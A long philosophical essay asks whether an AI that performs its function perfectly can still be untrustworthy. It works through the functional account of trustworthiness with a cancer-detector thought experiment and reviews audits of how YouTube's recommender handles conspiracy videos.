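# Can an AI That Performs Its Function Perfectly Still Be Untrustworthy?

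## Trust, reliance and the question about recommenders

Policymakers, companies and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for systems that people would do well to trust, but philosophers disagree about what a system must be like to qualify. Consider a recommender, a system that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. Suppose a company builds one to keep people watching, and it does this as well as any system could, but the videos it picks spread conspiracy theories among a great many viewers. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether this recommender is trustworthy.

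The answer looks like yes on the functional account that Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, two philosophers at the University of Glasgow, developed. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp 2023) holds that an AI is trustworthy in so far as it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup objected that this account gives the wrong result for the recommender, and Kelp and Simion (2024) defended that result in *Trustworthy AI*. The dispute rests on an older question, what trustworthiness adds to working well, which philosophers have mostly asked about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust between people as arguably the dominant paradigm.

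### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will behave as expected. People rely on buses to run on time and on chairs to hold them up. If the bus is late, nobody has betrayed the passengers, but a family that abandons one of its members has betrayed him. Garcia Martinez (2021) uses these cases in *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* to introduce the work of Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews who died in 2021 and did a good deal to clarify the difference between reliance and trust.

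In her best-known illustration, a man named John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. After enough days, his colleagues have good grounds to rely on him for one, and they may fairly be disappointed if he brings none. But they have no grounds to feel betrayed, because John never owed anyone a sandwich. Kelp and Simion read the case as separating two kinds of expectation. To expect something in the predictive sense is to think it likely, usually because of past experience. To expect it in the normative sense is to hold that someone ought to do it because some norm requires it. John's colleagues may expect sandwiches only in the predictive sense. Someone can also have the normative expectation without the predictive one, as when a lender insists that a friend ought to repay a loan while being fairly sure that he won't.

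The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts an earlier version of the example, in which the colleague brings too much food because he is a bad judge of quantities, and a co-worker relies on him by eating the leftovers. A small change makes this more than reliance. Suppose the two enjoy eating together, he describes what he plans to bring tomorrow, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. If he then arrives without lunch, she can reasonably expect an apology. The chance of lunch may be the same in both versions, but in the second he has something like a commitment to provide it.

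Not everyone reserves the word "trust" for the second version. Paul Faulkner, whose view the same encyclopedia entry describes, recognises two kinds. Predictive trust is reliance plus the belief that the other party will do what it is relied on to do, while affective trust includes the thought that it ought to. Only affective trust can be betrayed. His terms help clarify the dispute about the recommender. Anyone who has watched the system at work can trust it in the predictive sense to keep people watching, so the dispute has to be about something normative.

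On Hawley's view, as Garcia Martinez explains it, not relying on someone is different from distrusting them. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, or on friends to buy champagne five days a week, but it would be strange to call this distrust. To distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and still not rely on them to meet it. A doctor who never undertook to prescribe opioids therefore does not earn distrust by suggesting another treatment. Similarly, saying that a recommender should not be counted on for an accurate picture of the world is a much weaker charge than calling it untrustworthy. A poor record is enough to support the weaker charge, but the stronger one requires an obligation that the recommender fails to meet, and it is not obvious how a machine would acquire one.

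### What reliability lacks

Baier, whose 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* shaped much of the later discussion, thought that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on goodwill. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food in a shop. Customers who no longer trust one another may keep shopping there because they rely on everyone's fear of the new security guards, but they have lost confidence that the others mean them no harm. In another example, Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since his walks were never a kindness to them. As a first approximation, Baier says that people trust someone when they accept that this person's ill will could hurt them but do not expect any.

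Karen Jones made a similar argument in 1996 and applied it to machines. She held that only things with wills are fit objects of trust, because only they can have goodwill. She interpreted "will" broadly enough to include firms, government bodies and possibly artificial agents, but not ordinary machinery.

Trustworthiness takes more than goodwill, as Baier herself saw. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because she has gone beyond what the parents left in her care. Nancy Potter also requires more than a kind motive. For Potter, trustworthiness is a virtue, a settled part of a person's character. A trustworthy person looks after what others entrust to her and responds fittingly to their trust, given her relationship to them and the other virtues, such as justice and compassion,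 that the situation calls for.

*From Trust to Trustworthiness* sets out Jones's later, less demanding view, on which a trustworthy person is competent and responds directly to the fact that someone is counting on her. Jones starts from what people need the concept for. Townspeople can build embankments against a river that floods, but the river cannot take into account that anyone is depending on it. People can, and "trustworthy" picks out those who do. On this view, trustworthiness is something less than a virtue and can serve bad ends as well as good ones. That is a reason to hesitate before inferring that something is untrustworthy because it does harm. Even among philosophers who build much of human psychology into trust, not all think that a trustworthy agent must be a good one.

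Hawley's account of trustworthiness drops any requirement about motives. In Simion and Kelp's summary, she holds that trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments by being cautious about making new ones and diligent in keeping old ones. Commitments can be implicit, so a best friend who never promised to help in a crisis has still taken on a commitment to do so through her role in someone's life. Simion and Kelp's own account also disregards motives but replaces commitments with obligations. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, whatever their source. Their reasons for preferring obligations concern badly designed machines, such as a cancer detector that misses simple tumours.

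### Whether present AI can qualify

The first two proposals, goodwill and good character, seem to rule out the AI systems now in use, though not a future artificial agent with a will of its own. A recommender may model its users in great detail, but it is hard to see how it could wish them well or have the virtue of justice. Simion and Kelp count this against the proposals. They argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car or a manufacturing robot is trustworthy, and that the answer can be yes or no without anyone supposing that the car has a character. They also quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we are often content to trust without knowing much about the psychology of the one we trust. This remark supports their case less than they suggest, because trusting a stranger whose motives we don't know is different from trusting a thing we know has no motives.

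In 2020, Mark Ryan reasoned in the opposite direction, keeping the demanding conditions for trust and giving up the idea of trustworthy AI. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) sets out Ryan's argument, which covers three families of accounts of trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to act from goodwill, which AI cannot do. Normative accounts require a party that can be morally responsible for what it does, and Ryan thinks AI cannot be. Rational accounts treat trust as a calculation of how likely the other party is to perform. AI easily meets that standard, but Ryan replies that this is only reliance, and he concludes that people should speak of "reliable AI" instead. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, was blunter and called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Freiman's worry is partly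 practical, because people who treat a machine as able to bear responsibility may stop holding to account those who can.

If Ryan is right, the recommender is reliable at keeping people watching but neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and any complaint about conspiracy theories should go to the company. This resolves the puzzle, but it means critics of recommenders can no longer call the system itself untrustworthy. The argument is most open to challenge at its middle step, where Ryan assumes that only something morally responsible can be the object of a normative expectation. On the functional account, a norm is enough for such an expectation, as with a heart, which ought to pump blood and can fail to, though nobody holds it responsible.

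People call data, products and tools trustworthy all the time. In Kelp and Simion's example, a car owner says that she trusts her own car, which is nearly new and well maintained, but distrusts her neighbour's, which is falling apart and has not passed a safety test in years. Anyone who thinks that trust in machines is impossible has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken about what they are doing. Freiman discusses other defenders of trustworthy AI, who add that people trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions.

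This talk should probably count for something, but it falls well short of settling the matter. Much of it could express Faulkner's predictive trust, which the sceptics would accept but call reliance, and some of it may be no more literal than the complaint that a printer hates its owner. Kelp and Simion have a further argument, from medicine. They say that some AI systems are much better than human doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that patients will be worse off if they refuse to trust them. Telling patients that they may at least rely on the system does not help, since people may be unwilling to rely on what they do not trust. This is a good reason for wanting a concept of trustworthiness that machines can satisfy, but it does not show that people's existing concept is one.

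Carter and Nyrup agree with Simion and Kelp that AI can be trustworthy, and Nyrup also agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations. Carter and Nyrup disagree with the functional account about which AI systems are trustworthy, and resolving this requires being clear about what sort of trustworthiness is in question.

### Three ways of calling someone trustworthy

A father may be trustworthy to pick up his children from school. This is trustworthiness with regard to one kind of action, which philosophers write as "trustworthy to phi", where "phi" stands for the action. According to Simion and Kelp, someone is maximally trustworthy to phi if and only if he has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil his obligations to phi. The closer he comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy to phi he is. A father who reliably picks up his children may still be bad at other things,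 such as managing money.

Simion and Kelp call "George is a trustworthy babysitter" an attributive ascription, one that names a role instead of an action. For it to be true, George has to be trustworthy enough across the set of actions the role involves, such as watching and feeding the children. That set can depend on who is speaking. When Ann's patients call her a trustworthy physician, they may have somewhat different actions in mind than people with a stake in the hospital do.

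"George is trustworthy" is a predicative ascription because it names no role. Like the attributive form, which does name one, it ascribes trustworthiness simpliciter, meaning trustworthiness overall and not just with regard to one kind of action. For both forms, the context of the conversation determines which actions count, which Simion and Kelp call breadth, and how strong the disposition must be for each action, which they call depth. The predicative form has no role to narrow the range, so the speakers' practical interests alone determine which actions count.

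Trust can likewise be specific or general. One can trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter, or one can simply trust the neighbour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that trusting someone with particular tasks is basic and that general trust derives from it. Hawley, for instance, held that to trust a person in general is to rely on her to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. If overall trustworthiness likewise means meeting whatever obligations one has, a system with a single function and no obligations beyond it could meet them all, leaving no grounds for calling it untrustworthy.

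A minority of philosophers deny that trusting someone derives from trusting them to do particular things. Faulkner notes that an infant trusts its mother without having a particular task in mind. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust to love and friendship, which hardly anyone would analyse as loving or befriending a person for a list of things. If they are right, a perfect record on particular tasks might not add up to trustworthiness overall. But their examples are about intimacy between people, and it would be odd to suppose that anybody trusts a recommender the way an infant trusts its mother.

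A critic can accept that the recommender is trustworthy to keep people watching. It may even be maximally trustworthy in that respect, with the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations there. To call it untrustworthy overall, the critic has to find a further obligation, perhaps moral or social, that binds the recommender itself and that it fails to meet while working perfectly. This leaves open whether a system can be maximally trustworthy to perform its function and still be untrustworthy overall.

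## A cancer detector that misses simple tumours

Suppose a company sells an AI that looks for cancer in medical scans. Its design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours, so patients who have them get the all-clear. Hardly anyone would call this detector trustworthy, even though it works exactly as designed and has no bad motives. Simion and Kelp use the case to ask where a machine's obligations come from, because if they came only from its design, this detector would meet them all.

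They also describe a worse version, whose design includes a line that makes the system crash whenever it receives a scan of an ordinary tumour. Like the earlier version, this detector does what its design says but seems less trustworthy than one without the fault.

### Commitments written into a design

Hawley's account seems natural to apply to machines because it requires only that one avoid unfulfilled commitments, not that one have goodwill or virtue. An AI doesn't promise anything, but one might say that it takes on commitments through its design, so that a diagnostic system is "committed" to working in the ways its designers intended. Simion and Kelp consider this extension of Hawley's view, and the tumour case is their main argument against it. An ordinary detector and the flawed one both work as designed, so neither leaves a design commitment unfulfilled. The extended view therefore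 implies that they are equally trustworthy, and that even the detector that crashes is as trustworthy as the others.

Hawley faced a similar problem about people, who could apparently stay trustworthy by hardly ever committing to anything. She answers in the chapter *Trustworthiness* that friendship, work and other social engagements bring meta-commitments, which are commitments to take on further commitments later. In Garcia Martinez's example, a doctor is committed to working in the best interests of a patient's health. A doctor who avoided breaking promises by never agreeing to treat anyone would presumably fail to meet that commitment.

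Simion and Kelp argue that the same answer doesn't work for the detector. It would require the detector to have, just by being a cancer detector, a meta-commitment to have a design that covers simple tumours, and they reply that this commitment has no source. On the view they are testing, an AI's commitments come from its design, so this one would have to come from a design plan for cancer diagnostic AIs in general. Particular models and types of product have design plans, but nobody ever drew one up for the general kind.

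This argument refutes only the view that a machine's commitments come from its design plan, and Hawley's own role-based commitments don't depend on plans. Nobody designed the role of best friend, yet it brings commitments. A defender of Hawley could say that the detector's commitments likewise come from the role it has come to play in a hospital, where doctors may no longer check the scans it has cleared. Simion and Kelp could fairly ask why a role would commit a machine to anything, given that the machine never agreed to it and cannot turn it down.

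They also object that Hawley's account is negative, because one can satisfy it by having no commitments to break. They imagine a self-driving car that will not commit to driving a passenger to City Hall, or to anything else. It breaks no commitments, but it is surely less trustworthy than a car that accepts the trip and sometimes fails to complete it. Meta-commitments would explain why a human taxi driver who refused every passenger was untrustworthy, so the force of this objection depends on whether machines can have meta-commitments too.

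### Functions with a history

Simion and Kelp instead derive a machine's obligations from its functions, which they divide into two sorts. A design function is what the designers intended a thing to do. A thing can have a design function without ever fulfilling it, as Simion and Kelp illustrate with the many objects in the Museum of Failed Inventions. An etiological function (one based on causes or origins) comes from a history of success. It is what earlier things of the same type did that brought a benefit and so helps explain why the type still exists.

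Hearts have an etiological function without having a designer. They kept people's ancestors alive by pumping blood, which is part of why hearts still exist. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise benefited nobody, so making it is not their function. A knife usually has both sorts of function. Its maker intended it to cut, and earlier knives did cut, which benefited their users and helps explain why people still make knives.

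A thing's function sets a standard that it can meet or fail to meet. Kelp and Simion explain this by distinguishing normal functioning, normal conditions and function fulfilment. For a heart, normal functioning is beating at a certain rate, normal conditions are being connected to arteries and veins in the right way, and function fulfilment is pumping blood. The heart ought to beat at that rate, and when it does so in those conditions, it ought to pump blood. Kelp and Simion call such requirements a thing's obligations, and a heart that fails to pump breaches one of them.

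The conditions matter because a thing can fail to do its job without breaching any obligation. Kelp and Simion give the example of a GPS that nobody installs in a car, which guides no one but breaches no obligation because it is not in normal conditions. A GPS in a car that nobody drives is in normal conditions but never running, and they say it breaches no obligation either. For a cancer detector, normal conditions presumably include a legible scan from a suitable scanner, so missing a tumour in a badly blurred image would not count against it.

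If the idle GPS breaches no obligations because it isn't running, then neither does the detector that crashes on a scan of an ordinary tumour, even though it is the most obviously untrustworthy of the detectors. To avoid this result, Kelp and Simion need to distinguish failing to run from having no occasion to run. The GPS is idle because nobody has started the car. A heart that stops has failed, since hearts ought to beat, and so has a detector that crashes when it receives a good scan. Kelp and Simion don't draw this distinction themselves, but their remark that a heart should beat at a certain rate suggests that they would accept it.

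Functions can also explain norms that Hawley explains through commitments. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley treats an assertion as a promise to speak truthfully, which the speaker keeps or breaks by making it. Simion and Kelp instead argue that people keep telling each other things partly because this has benefited hearers by giving them knowledge, so an assertion made without knowledge is a malfunction. Their explanation doesn't depend on a promise, so it is easier to extend to things that cannot make one.

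Design norms and etiological norms usually require the same thing, because designers usually want their products to work in ways that have proved reliable. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norm overrides the design norm, because the priority for anything with a function is to fulfil it reliably. A product that works in the etiologically proper way does this, but one that works as its designer intended does so only if the designer got things right. Simion and Kelp add that when people discover a more reliable way for a product to do its job, later designs tend to adopt it.

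This gives Simion and Kelp the verdict they want about the flawed detector. It meets all its design norms, but cancer detectors continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, and this one cannot recognise the most ordinary ones. It is therefore malfunctioning etiologically, and the etiological norm takes priority. The general kind "cancer diagnostic AI" has no design plan, but it does have a history, and they derive the missing obligation from that history.

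The point about later designs gives the override rule little support. It shows that manufacturers tend to correct bad designs, but the uncorrected machines may still have had no obligation to work any better. The tumour case itself is better evidence, since it is hard to believe that a detector that misses simple tumours would become trustworthy if the company wrote that limitation into its specification. Designers can still add to what history requires, because the rule applies only where the norms conflict. If they intend a new detector to find a rare cancer that no earlier system could find, this doesn't conflict with the history of detectors, so a detector that misses the rare cancer fails to meet an obligation.

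### Measuring how trustworthy a detector is

An AI's trustworthiness to phi, like a person's, depends on how strongly it is disposed to meet its obligations to phi, but Simion and Kelp count only the obligations that come from its functions. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) explain in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* that a disposition is stronger the more likely someone is to do what they ought to when the obligation arises and conditions are suitable.

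They illustrate this with washing up. George generally washes the dishes when he ought to, but not during the Eurovision final or when he is about to finish a book. Ann also stops for Eurovision but not for a book, so she is more trustworthy to wash the dishes. Whether either counts as trustworthy depends on the context, because the standard would be higher for restaurant dishwashers than for teenagers helping at home.

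In an invented example, two detectors examine the same 1,000 scans. Each scan shows one tumour. Of these tumours, 900 are ordinary and 100 are rare. The flawed detector finds all the rare tumours and none of the ordinary ones, which is exactly what its designers built it to do. The standard detector finds most of the tumours, though its designers meant it to find all of them.

| Invented figures | Flawed detector | Standard detector |
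|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tumours found, out of 900 | 0 | 810 |
| Rare tumours found, out of 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Share found of the tumours its design covers | 100% | 89% |
| Share found of all tumours | 10% | 89% |

In Simion and Kelp's comparison, both detectors follow their designs perfectly, so judging them by design alone makes them equally trustworthy. But any real standard detector would make a few mistakes, and the flawed detector would then wrongly rank higher on design, by 100% to 89%. Judging them by their etiological obligation to recognise tumours gives the right order, with the standard detector at 89% and the flawed one at 10%. Neither is maximally trustworthy to recognise tumours, since even the standard detector misses 110 of them.

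The ranking depends on which action "phi" stands for. The flawed detector is more trustworthy to recognise rare tumours (100% against 80%), and a doctor puzzled by an unusual scan might sensibly consult it. This is consistent with its being much less trustworthy to recognise tumours in general.

The example so far leaves out false alarms. A detector that reported cancer in every scan would find all 1,000 tumours but would be useless. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, notes that developers train these systems for both sensitivity (finding tumours that are there) and specificity (not reporting tumours that aren't). A detector plausibly has obligations of both kinds. The functional account can assign it a degree of trustworthiness for each, but the definitions provide no way to compare a detector that misses fewer tumours with one that raises fewer false alarms. The original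 tumour case avoids this difficulty because the ordinary detector meets obligations that the flawed one fails to meet, and the flawed one has no compensating advantage.

Kelp and Simion also take breakdowns into account, counting both how strongly a system is disposed to function normally and how strongly it is disposed to fulfil its function when it does. They give no formula for combining the two, but in the invented example one could multiply them. If the standard detector froze at random on one scan in ten, it would find about 80% of the tumours (0.9 × 89%) instead of 89%.

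### Choosing the type

A thing has an etiological function as a member of a type, and the flawed detector belongs to more than one type. If hospitals have kept buying the same model for ten years because it finds rare tumours that radiologists miss, then finding rare tumours explains why the model line still exists. Recognising ordinary tumours doesn't help explain this, since no copy has ever done it. As a member of its model line, the detector therefore fulfils its etiological function perfectly, but as a cancer detector it malfunctions. Simion and Kelp reach their verdict by choosing the broader type, cancer detectors, and they don't argue for that choice.

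Even the broader type may not settle the matter. In Carter's example of bladder cancer, AI systems can now predict from a tumour's appearance whether the disease will spread, more reliably than people using standard tools. He says this accuracy explains why people continue to use them. But if hospitals keep such systems mainly for what doctors find difficult, the ability to recognise simple tumours might do little to explain why they are still used. Simion and Kelp could answer that a hospital would soon get rid of a system that gave the all-clear to patients with obvious cancers. This is probably true of a system that examines scans on its own, but less clear for one that only gives a second opinion after a radiologist has looked. What a cancer detector ought to do therefore depends on empirical facts about why hospitals keep using cancer detectors, which we can't learn from the name alone.

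One way to choose the type is to ask what people keep the system for. If hospitals use the model only to look for rare tumours after a radiologist has checked for the common ones, it seems fair to treat it as a rare-tumour detector, and missing common tumours is no malfunction. If they use it to screen patients, it belongs with other screening systems and falls far short of what they ought to do. The manufacturer could not change this by labelling the model "rare tumours only" while selling it to hospitals for general screening. This rule fits the spirit of the functional account, which explains a thing's function by what keeps it in existence. Identical software could then be trustworthy to do its job in one hospital and not in another, because it would have a different job in each.

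### The first detector

The first system of a new kind poses a harder problem, because no earlier systems of that kind have benefited anyone. On a strict reading of the definition, it has no etiological function, only a design function, so nothing can override a bad design. Suppose the engineers who built the first cancer detector had deliberately made it crash on ordinary tumours. It would have met all its functional obligations and so counted as maximally trustworthy. An identical copy built ten years later, after better detectors had given the type a history of success, would count as untrustworthy. This is odd, because both detectors would miss the same tumours.

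The design function may be enough to explain what is wrong with a merely careless design. If the engineers intended the first detector to find all kinds of tumours but made a mistake, it fails to do what they intended, as failed inventions do. But someone who extends Hawley's view to machines can give the same answer. If a machine's commitment came from its designers' aim instead of their detailed plan, it would also go unfulfilled when the plan was bad. The deliberate crash is harder to explain on either view, because there the engineers got what they wanted.

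Carter's description of how developers train detectors suggests another possible answer, though he doesn't offer it as one. Developers repeatedly adjust a system to make it more accurate, and it becomes valuable to them only to the extent that this works. A first detector might get its function from this process, because its developers kept the adjustments that helped it find tumours. But the process covers only the images they train it on. If those images include no ordinary tumours, the developers can't keep adjustments for helping the detector recognise them, so its function leaves out ordinary tumours, just as its design does.

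It seems more promising to put the first AI detector in an older type. Doctors looked for tumours in scans and tissue samples long before AI, and those methods stayed in use because they found tumours. If the new system belongs to the same type, it has an obligation to recognise simple tumours from its first day in use. This gives the right verdict, but only by stretching the type to include methods that work very differently, and it would not help with an AI that did something nobody had done before. Simion and Kelp need either to accept types this broad or to allow that obligations can sometimes come from benefits a system has yet to bring.

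### Trustworthiness without a mind

Despite these difficulties, the functional account explains how a machine could be trustworthy or untrustworthy without having a mind. Even if no AI could have anything like a will or character, the standard detector would still be more trustworthy for recognising tumours than the flawed one. The account also distinguishes trustworthiness from predictability. The flawed detector predictably misses every ordinary tumour, but it is untrustworthy because it ought to find them.

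Carter considers the objection that obligations reintroduce psychology into the account, since having an obligation seems to require at least as much psychology as having goodwill. He thinks this objection is uncharitable. Many human obligations, such as those people take on by making agreements, depend on psychology, but the functional account needs only the sort of obligation that a heart has to pump blood. He argues that anyone who denies that an AI can have this sort of obligation must deny either that AIs have etiological functions or that such functions generate norms. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, questions the step from functions to obligations. Carter would grant that step and look for the account's weaknesses in machines whose functions are less closely tied to accuracy than a cancer detector's.

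## What YouTube's recommender does with conspiracy videos

Carter's main objection to the functional account rests on YouTube's recommender, which Carter calls "a known source of conspiratorial content". This could mean that the recommender shows people conspiracy videos, that it shows them more of these than they would otherwise choose, or that it changes what they believe. The first claim can be true without the other two. For example, a library that stocks books about conspiracy theories exposes its readers to them, but it might steer readers towards fewer of these books than they came in looking for, and most borrowers might not believe them.

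Researchers have good evidence that YouTube's recommender exposes people to conspiracy videos. For the years since 2019, the evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't amplify them, though that evidence concerns political extremism more than conspiracy theories. The largest experiments on how recommendations affect people's opinions didn't involve conspiracy theories.

### How the recommender ranks videos

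YouTube has too many videos to score every one each time somebody opens the site. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that splits the work into candidate generation and ranking. Candidate generation narrows the collection to a few hundred videos that may be relevant to the user (del Río, 2016, lecture slides on the paper). Ranking then scores these candidates and puts the highest scorers at the top of the user's list.

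In the 2016 system, the score estimated how long the user would watch, not how likely the user was to click. The engineers produced it with weighted logistic regression, as a 2016 summary of the paper explains. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click, which are the number of times people clicked on similar videos divided by the number of times they saw them and didn't click. The weighted version multiplies each click by the minutes watched afterward, so a click that leads to twenty minutes of viewing counts twenty times as much as one that leads to a single minute. The odds then equal the total minutes watched divided by the number of times people didn't click. When clicks are rare, this is close to the average number of minutes watched each time a video is shown.

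In an invented example, the system has shown two videos 1,000 times each. One is a comedy clip and the other is a long documentary claiming that aliens built the pyramids.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 showings | Comedy clip | Pyramid documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 50 |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 2 | 20 |
| Total minutes watched | 400 | 1,000 |
| Minutes watched per showing | 0.40 | 1.00 |
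| Score (minutes ÷ showings without a click) | 0.50 | 1.05 |

The comedy clip gets four times as many clicks, but the documentary ranks higher because the few people who click on it stay much longer. The calculation doesn't depend on whether aliens built the pyramids, so an accurate documentary about Egyptian builders would get the same score if people watched it for as long.

Ranking by watch time therefore favours conspiracy videos only if they hold attention unusually well. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) cites research suggesting that they do, because they tend to be novel and provocative. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, denied that extreme content was more engaging. Faddoul and his co-authors were sceptical, partly because Mark Zuckerberg had said the opposite about social media.

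YouTube has also said that its algorithm considers more than watch time. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* lists viewers' satisfaction among the other factors and adds that the weight of each factor changes over time. Including satisfaction could change which video the algorithm favors. Suppose a company surveys viewers and counts only the minutes they were glad to have spent. If that is 90% of the minutes for the comedy clip but 30% for the documentary, the clip scores 0.36 minutes per showing and the documentary 0.30. But satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy either, and a viewer convinced by the documentary may be very satisfied with it.

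### Exposure before and after 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules, and less content that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about events such as 9/11. In June it said people were spending over 50% less time watching such videos from recommendations, and in December it raised the figure to 70%. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, point out that the 70% covered only "non-subscribed recommendations", and that nobody had sufficiently explored the implications of this restriction.

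Faddoul and his co-authors checked YouTube's claims from outside the company. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the newest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended after it. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used a text classifier to estimate how likely each one was to be conspiratorial, based on its title, transcript and comments. They analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

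Faddoul and colleagues estimated that conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at the peak in late 2018. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June, which roughly fits YouTube's account, but it then rose again. When they gave more weight to recommendations that followed popular videos, they found that conspiracy videos were only 40% less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced its changes.

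The improvement was also uneven. The researchers rarely saw recommendations for videos on the topics YouTube had named in its announcement, but they still found many about QAnon, alien visitors and the end of the world. Ten channels that had supplied over 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations fell to under 0.5%, while five others rose from under 0.5% to 25%. The researchers inferred that YouTube could detect such videos and that mainly policy determined which ones it demoted.

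These figures describe what YouTube recommended by default, since the researchers collected them without logging in or keeping a viewing history. People who often watch conspiracy videos would presumably have been recommended more of them. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* notes that most studies in this field have also ignored personalisation.

Carter relies on a different audit, *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition* (2020), which he wrote with Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and others. It tested whether innocent-looking interests could lead to conspiracy theories. It covered six topics: tiny houses, fitness, natural foods, firearms, martial arts and "gurus", a group that included Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro. In August and September 2019, after YouTube had announced its changes, a program entered 30 search terms, took the top five results for each,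 took five recommendations from each of those and continued until it was five layers deep. This produced 3,905 entries per search term and 117,150 altogether, many of them repeats.

Three people then rated the 100 most recommended videos for each topic. Of the guru videos still available, 47.5% were conspiratorial, compared with 11.5% for natural foods, 9.6% for firearms and 3% for tiny houses. The study shows that a viewer could get from any of the six topics to conspiracy videos by following recommendations, though it wasn't designed to find out how many viewers do.

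The 47.5% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it combines severe conspiracy theories, in which powerful people systematically distort the evidence of what they are doing, with milder claims that powerful forces influence or try to influence the video's topic. A sober documentary about lobbying by food companies might well count as mild. The study also offers only weak evidence of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more extreme the further a viewer follows them. Guru videos dominated the deepest layer, but among the harmless videos as well as the conspiratorial ones.

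### Whether the recommender amplifies them

Carter cites this audit to support the claim that YouTube recommends a disproportionate amount of conspiratorial content relative to what people search for. But Alfano and colleagues say in a note that, without a neutral baseline, they could show that the recommender promotes conspiracy theories but not that it promotes them more than an alternative would. Someone who searches for Jordan Peterson, for example, might find just as many conspiracy videos without any recommendations.

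To study how real people reach such videos, Chen and her co-authors recruited 1,181 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension. It recorded what they watched between July and December 2020 and what YouTube recommended alongside it. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised ones, and extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists.

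According to Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), only 15% of participants saw a video from an alternative channel and 6% saw one from an extremist channel. Most of these viewers subscribed to channels of the kind they were watching. Of the participants who didn't subscribe to any such channel, only 3% followed a recommendation to one. Chen and colleagues call their results a lower bound and note that even a low rate could do a lot of damage across all of YouTube's users. Subscriptions also don't show how people came to want a channel's videos, and Chen and colleagues mention that the people most open to these channels may have found them before 2019.

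*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations with people's own choices more directly. Its main experiment used 125 viewing histories from real Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022 and deliberately selected to include many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that the recommender had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One played the "up next" video, one chose at random from the sidebar and one chose at random from the homepage.

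On average, the bots that followed the recommender ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, which suggests that the recommender wasn't pushing people towards extremes. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, some bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebars after they had watched about 30 to 40 moderate ones, although a few still appeared on their homepages after 90.

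This is good evidence against the popular claim that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos, at least since 2019. It is weaker evidence about conspiracy theories, because the researchers scored channels by political leaning, and some conspiracy theories, such as those about the pyramids, have no obvious leaning. The results were similar when the researchers scored channels by how anti-establishment they were, which is probably more relevant to conspiracy theories.

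A deeper problem is that the real people had been using YouTube too, so recommendations had already helped shape their histories. The experiment compares following recommendations blindly with choosing among recommendations and everything else. It doesn't compare YouTube with a version without a recommender. If recommendations gave someone a taste for far-right videos in 2018, the experiment would count that taste as the person's own preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues recognise that preferences and recommendations influence each other, but their method can measure only what recommendations add from a given point on.

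*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a less reassuring study, in which Haroon and co-authors used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users towards ideologically extreme videos. They also found that extremity increased slightly as accounts followed more recommendations. But the study didn't compare these accounts with people making their own choices, so even biased recommendations might have been milder than what a similar person would have chosen.

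### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The recommender's current behaviour has become harder to study. Researchers audited YouTube so often largely because its programming interface made audits easy, but according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the interface no longer supports this kind of study. Some new publications also describe old behaviour. For example, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) reports on bots that browsed YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign.

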